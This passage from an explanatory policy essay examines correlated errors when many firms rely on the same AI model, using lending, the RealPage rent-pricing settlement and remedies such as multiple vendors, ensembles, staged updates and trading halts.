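Regulators would need to know who uses which model before they could measure whether the users' errors differ, but authorities have only irregular and narrow data about which financial firms use AI and how, according to the FSB's report. The FSB also notes that firms that customise a language model usually keep its pre-trained core, so a list of customised models would overstate their diversity. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes a follow-up on how authorities can monitor AI adoption and firms' reliance on a few suppliers.

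A mandate would cost small firms the most in proportion to their size. If building and checking a distinctive model costs £200,000 a year, that is 0.01% of a £2 billion loan book but 1% of a £20 million one. Small firms also have too few cases to show that they comply. A lender with 200 usable cases a year would expect two joint failures with another lender if the true rate is 1%, and four if it is 2%. One year's results could not reliably distinguish between the two rates.

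The regulator could run a common set of test cases itself and exempt small firms from the rest of the duty. If the purpose is to prevent simultaneous losses, the exemption would do little harm, since large lenders lend most of the money and most users stay on the best model anyway in Belgaid's calculation. It would do more harm to a borrower who can apply only to small local lenders that all use the same default settings.

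### The RealPage settlement

A US court has already ordered RealPage to redesign its software, which recommends rents to competing landlords. A ProPublica investigation reported in 2022 that the software was helping landlords set rents in a way that could resemble a cartel. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage used landlords' private data to advise their competitors and that its software aligned their prices. RealPage agreed to settle without admitting the allegations.

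To recommend a rent, the software estimates how demand for a type of flat responds to its price. A new building has too little history for this, so RealPage borrows data from another property or uses a "synthetic curve", which it creates without any transaction data. If two competing buildings get the same curve, the software will tend to move their rents in the same way. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) deals with this and several other features:

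| Feature | New rule for RealPage | Must landlords' results differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curves | Different owners in the same local area may not get the same one | No, but the curves can't be identical |
| Data behind each recommendation | No private data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions | No, but some inputs will differ |
| Automatic acceptance of prices | Each landlord must set its own limits | No |
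| Range of recommended prices | Landlords must be able to go as far below it as above it | No |

The first rule is close to a heterogeneity requirement for one component. The last two are closer to a configurability mandate and have its usual weakness, since every landlord could choose the same limit, such as 5%. Landlords can also keep using the same underlying models of demand and lease renewals, which RealPage may train on pooled private data that is at least a year old and not from current leases. If one of these models underestimates demand from students, for example, it may do so for many landlords at once.

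The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes an exception for owners with too little data. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use another owner's data. The data must come from a different local area, and RealPage can't use it for two competing owners in the same area. This lets smaller landlords keep using the software without giving them all the same substitute data. A similar exception would be sensible for small lenders.

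The settlement also shows how a regulator could check such rules. A monitor paid by RealPage can inspect the code and documents about how RealPage trains its models, and reports every year for at least three years. A company officer has to audit the user-controlled features regularly. The monitor can check RealPage's records to see whether two landlords have the same curve. That is much easier than inspecting every landlord, or than deciding how different their rents should be, which the settlement doesn't attempt.

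*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that the judge approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its title but preliminary in its summary, though the US Department of Justice treated the judgment as entered in a later filing. The version proposed in November 2025 lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

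Landlords also face restrictions. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, accepted limits on the pricing software it uses, according to Courthouse News. In July 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) proposed a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge. No known study has measured whether rents have become less aligned since RealPage changed its software.

The RealPage judgment was based on competition law, which would not cover most correlated failures. Ten lenders that wrongly refuse the same applicant because they bought the same score have not conspired. Competition law could even obstruct a mandate. The judgment treats a landlord's software settings as competitively sensitive and stops RealPage from passing them on through its pricing products. If lenders had to differ, they would need to know their competitors' settings, and a meeting to agree on who takes which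 threshold could look like collusion. The model's maker or the regulator would therefore have to coordinate the differences.

### Other remedies on the same tests

Several other remedies could reduce correlated failure without requiring users of a shared model to configure it differently. They help with different problems, and firms would adopt some of them without a law.

| Remedy | Helps an applicant the shared model misjudges? | Helps against simultaneous losses? | What a regulator would check | Would firms do it anyway? |
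|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among equally good models | Yes, if some of the models are right | Not much, as every firm ends up with the same mix | Records of each draw | Possibly, since accuracy hardly changes |
| Models from several makers | Yes, if their errors differ | Yes, if their errors differ | Which base model each firm uses | Often not, if one model is best |
| One combined ensemble | It makes fewer mistakes, but every firm makes them | Errors are smaller but still shared | The ensemble itself | Yes, if the makers cooperate |
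| Staged updates | No | Yes, if a new fault shows quickly | Installation dates | Makers often would |
| Trading halts | No | Sometimes | The exchange's rules | Many exchanges already do |

A lender could add the randomness that Kathleen Creel favours by keeping several models that are about equally accurate and drawing one at random for each case. Suppose there are ten models, nine of which misjudge Ana. If ten lenders all use the same randomly chosen model, the chance that they all refuse her is 90%. If each lender draws its own, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If only five models misjudge her, separate draws cut the chance from 50% to 0.1%. But random choice doesn't help if all ten models misjudge her, and models that differ only in their training runs tend to share most of their mistakes.

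The lenders have to draw separately. If the vendor draws one model for Ana and sends the resulting score to every lender, their decisions about her will be correlated again. Each lender should also keep the same draw for the same person. Otherwise, someone who wants to get a fraudulent payment past a bank can keep trying until a lenient model comes up. With a 5% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%.

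Random choice helps a deposit insurer less. Over thousands of loans, each lender uses every model for about a tenth of its decisions. If one model goes badly wrong in a recession, each of the ten lenders takes a tenth of the losses. If each lender had its own model, one lender would take all of them. As in the example of the two banks, sharing the losses is better if every lender can survive its share and worse if none can.

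Using models from several makers reduces correlation more reliably than configuring one model differently, and it doesn't require every user to leave the most popular model. By Begin and colleagues' figures, ten lenders count as 1.4 independent ones if they share a model and as 2.2 if they use ten different makers. If a market-share cap split them equally between two makers, they would count as about 1.7, nearly half the improvement for moving only five lenders. The cap should apply to base models rather than brands, and lenders should not each average the two models, because all ten would then be alike again.

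An ensemble takes the averaging further by combining everyone's models into one. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an ensemble can do at least as well as the separate models in it, and often better, but they doubt it is practical. Makers would have to let a competitor or a joint body run their models.

In lending, an ensemble also has a drawback. Suppose three models each independently misjudge 10% of good borrowers. If three lenders each use a different model, all three refuse 0.1% of good borrowers. If all three lenders use the models' majority decision, each wrongly refuses only 2.8%, but they all refuse the same people. The ensemble helps the average applicant but harms the few it rejects, who might otherwise have got a loan from another lender. An ensemble would be more attractive in hiring, where the number of jobs is largely fixed and picking better candidates matters more than how many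 people get through a screen.

Staged updates are the easiest of these remedies to justify, and CrowdStrike adopted them for its pattern files after its 2024 outage. They work only if a fault appears before the next group of users installs the update. A computer crash shows up in minutes, but it may take two years to discover that a credit model has become too lenient, because the borrowers have to stop paying first. A lender that waited that long for every update would be using an outdated model. It makes more sense for lenders to run the old and new versions on past applicants and investigate the cases where they disagree, but this misses mistakes that both versions make.

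Trading halts, or circuit breakers, give people time to find out why prices are falling. US exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. The flash crash is some evidence that halts help. According to Meng and Chen, an order to sell about 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, set off a fall of about 5% in five minutes. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after. The FSB thinks that circuit breakers could also help with correlated AI trading, but warns that firms could make a crisis worse if they all switch off their own automated systems at once.

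China's experience was much less encouraging. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market early when they fell 7%. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again on the fourth, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule. It probably failed partly because a halt at a known price gives every trader the same incentive to sell before the market gets there, whichever model they use.
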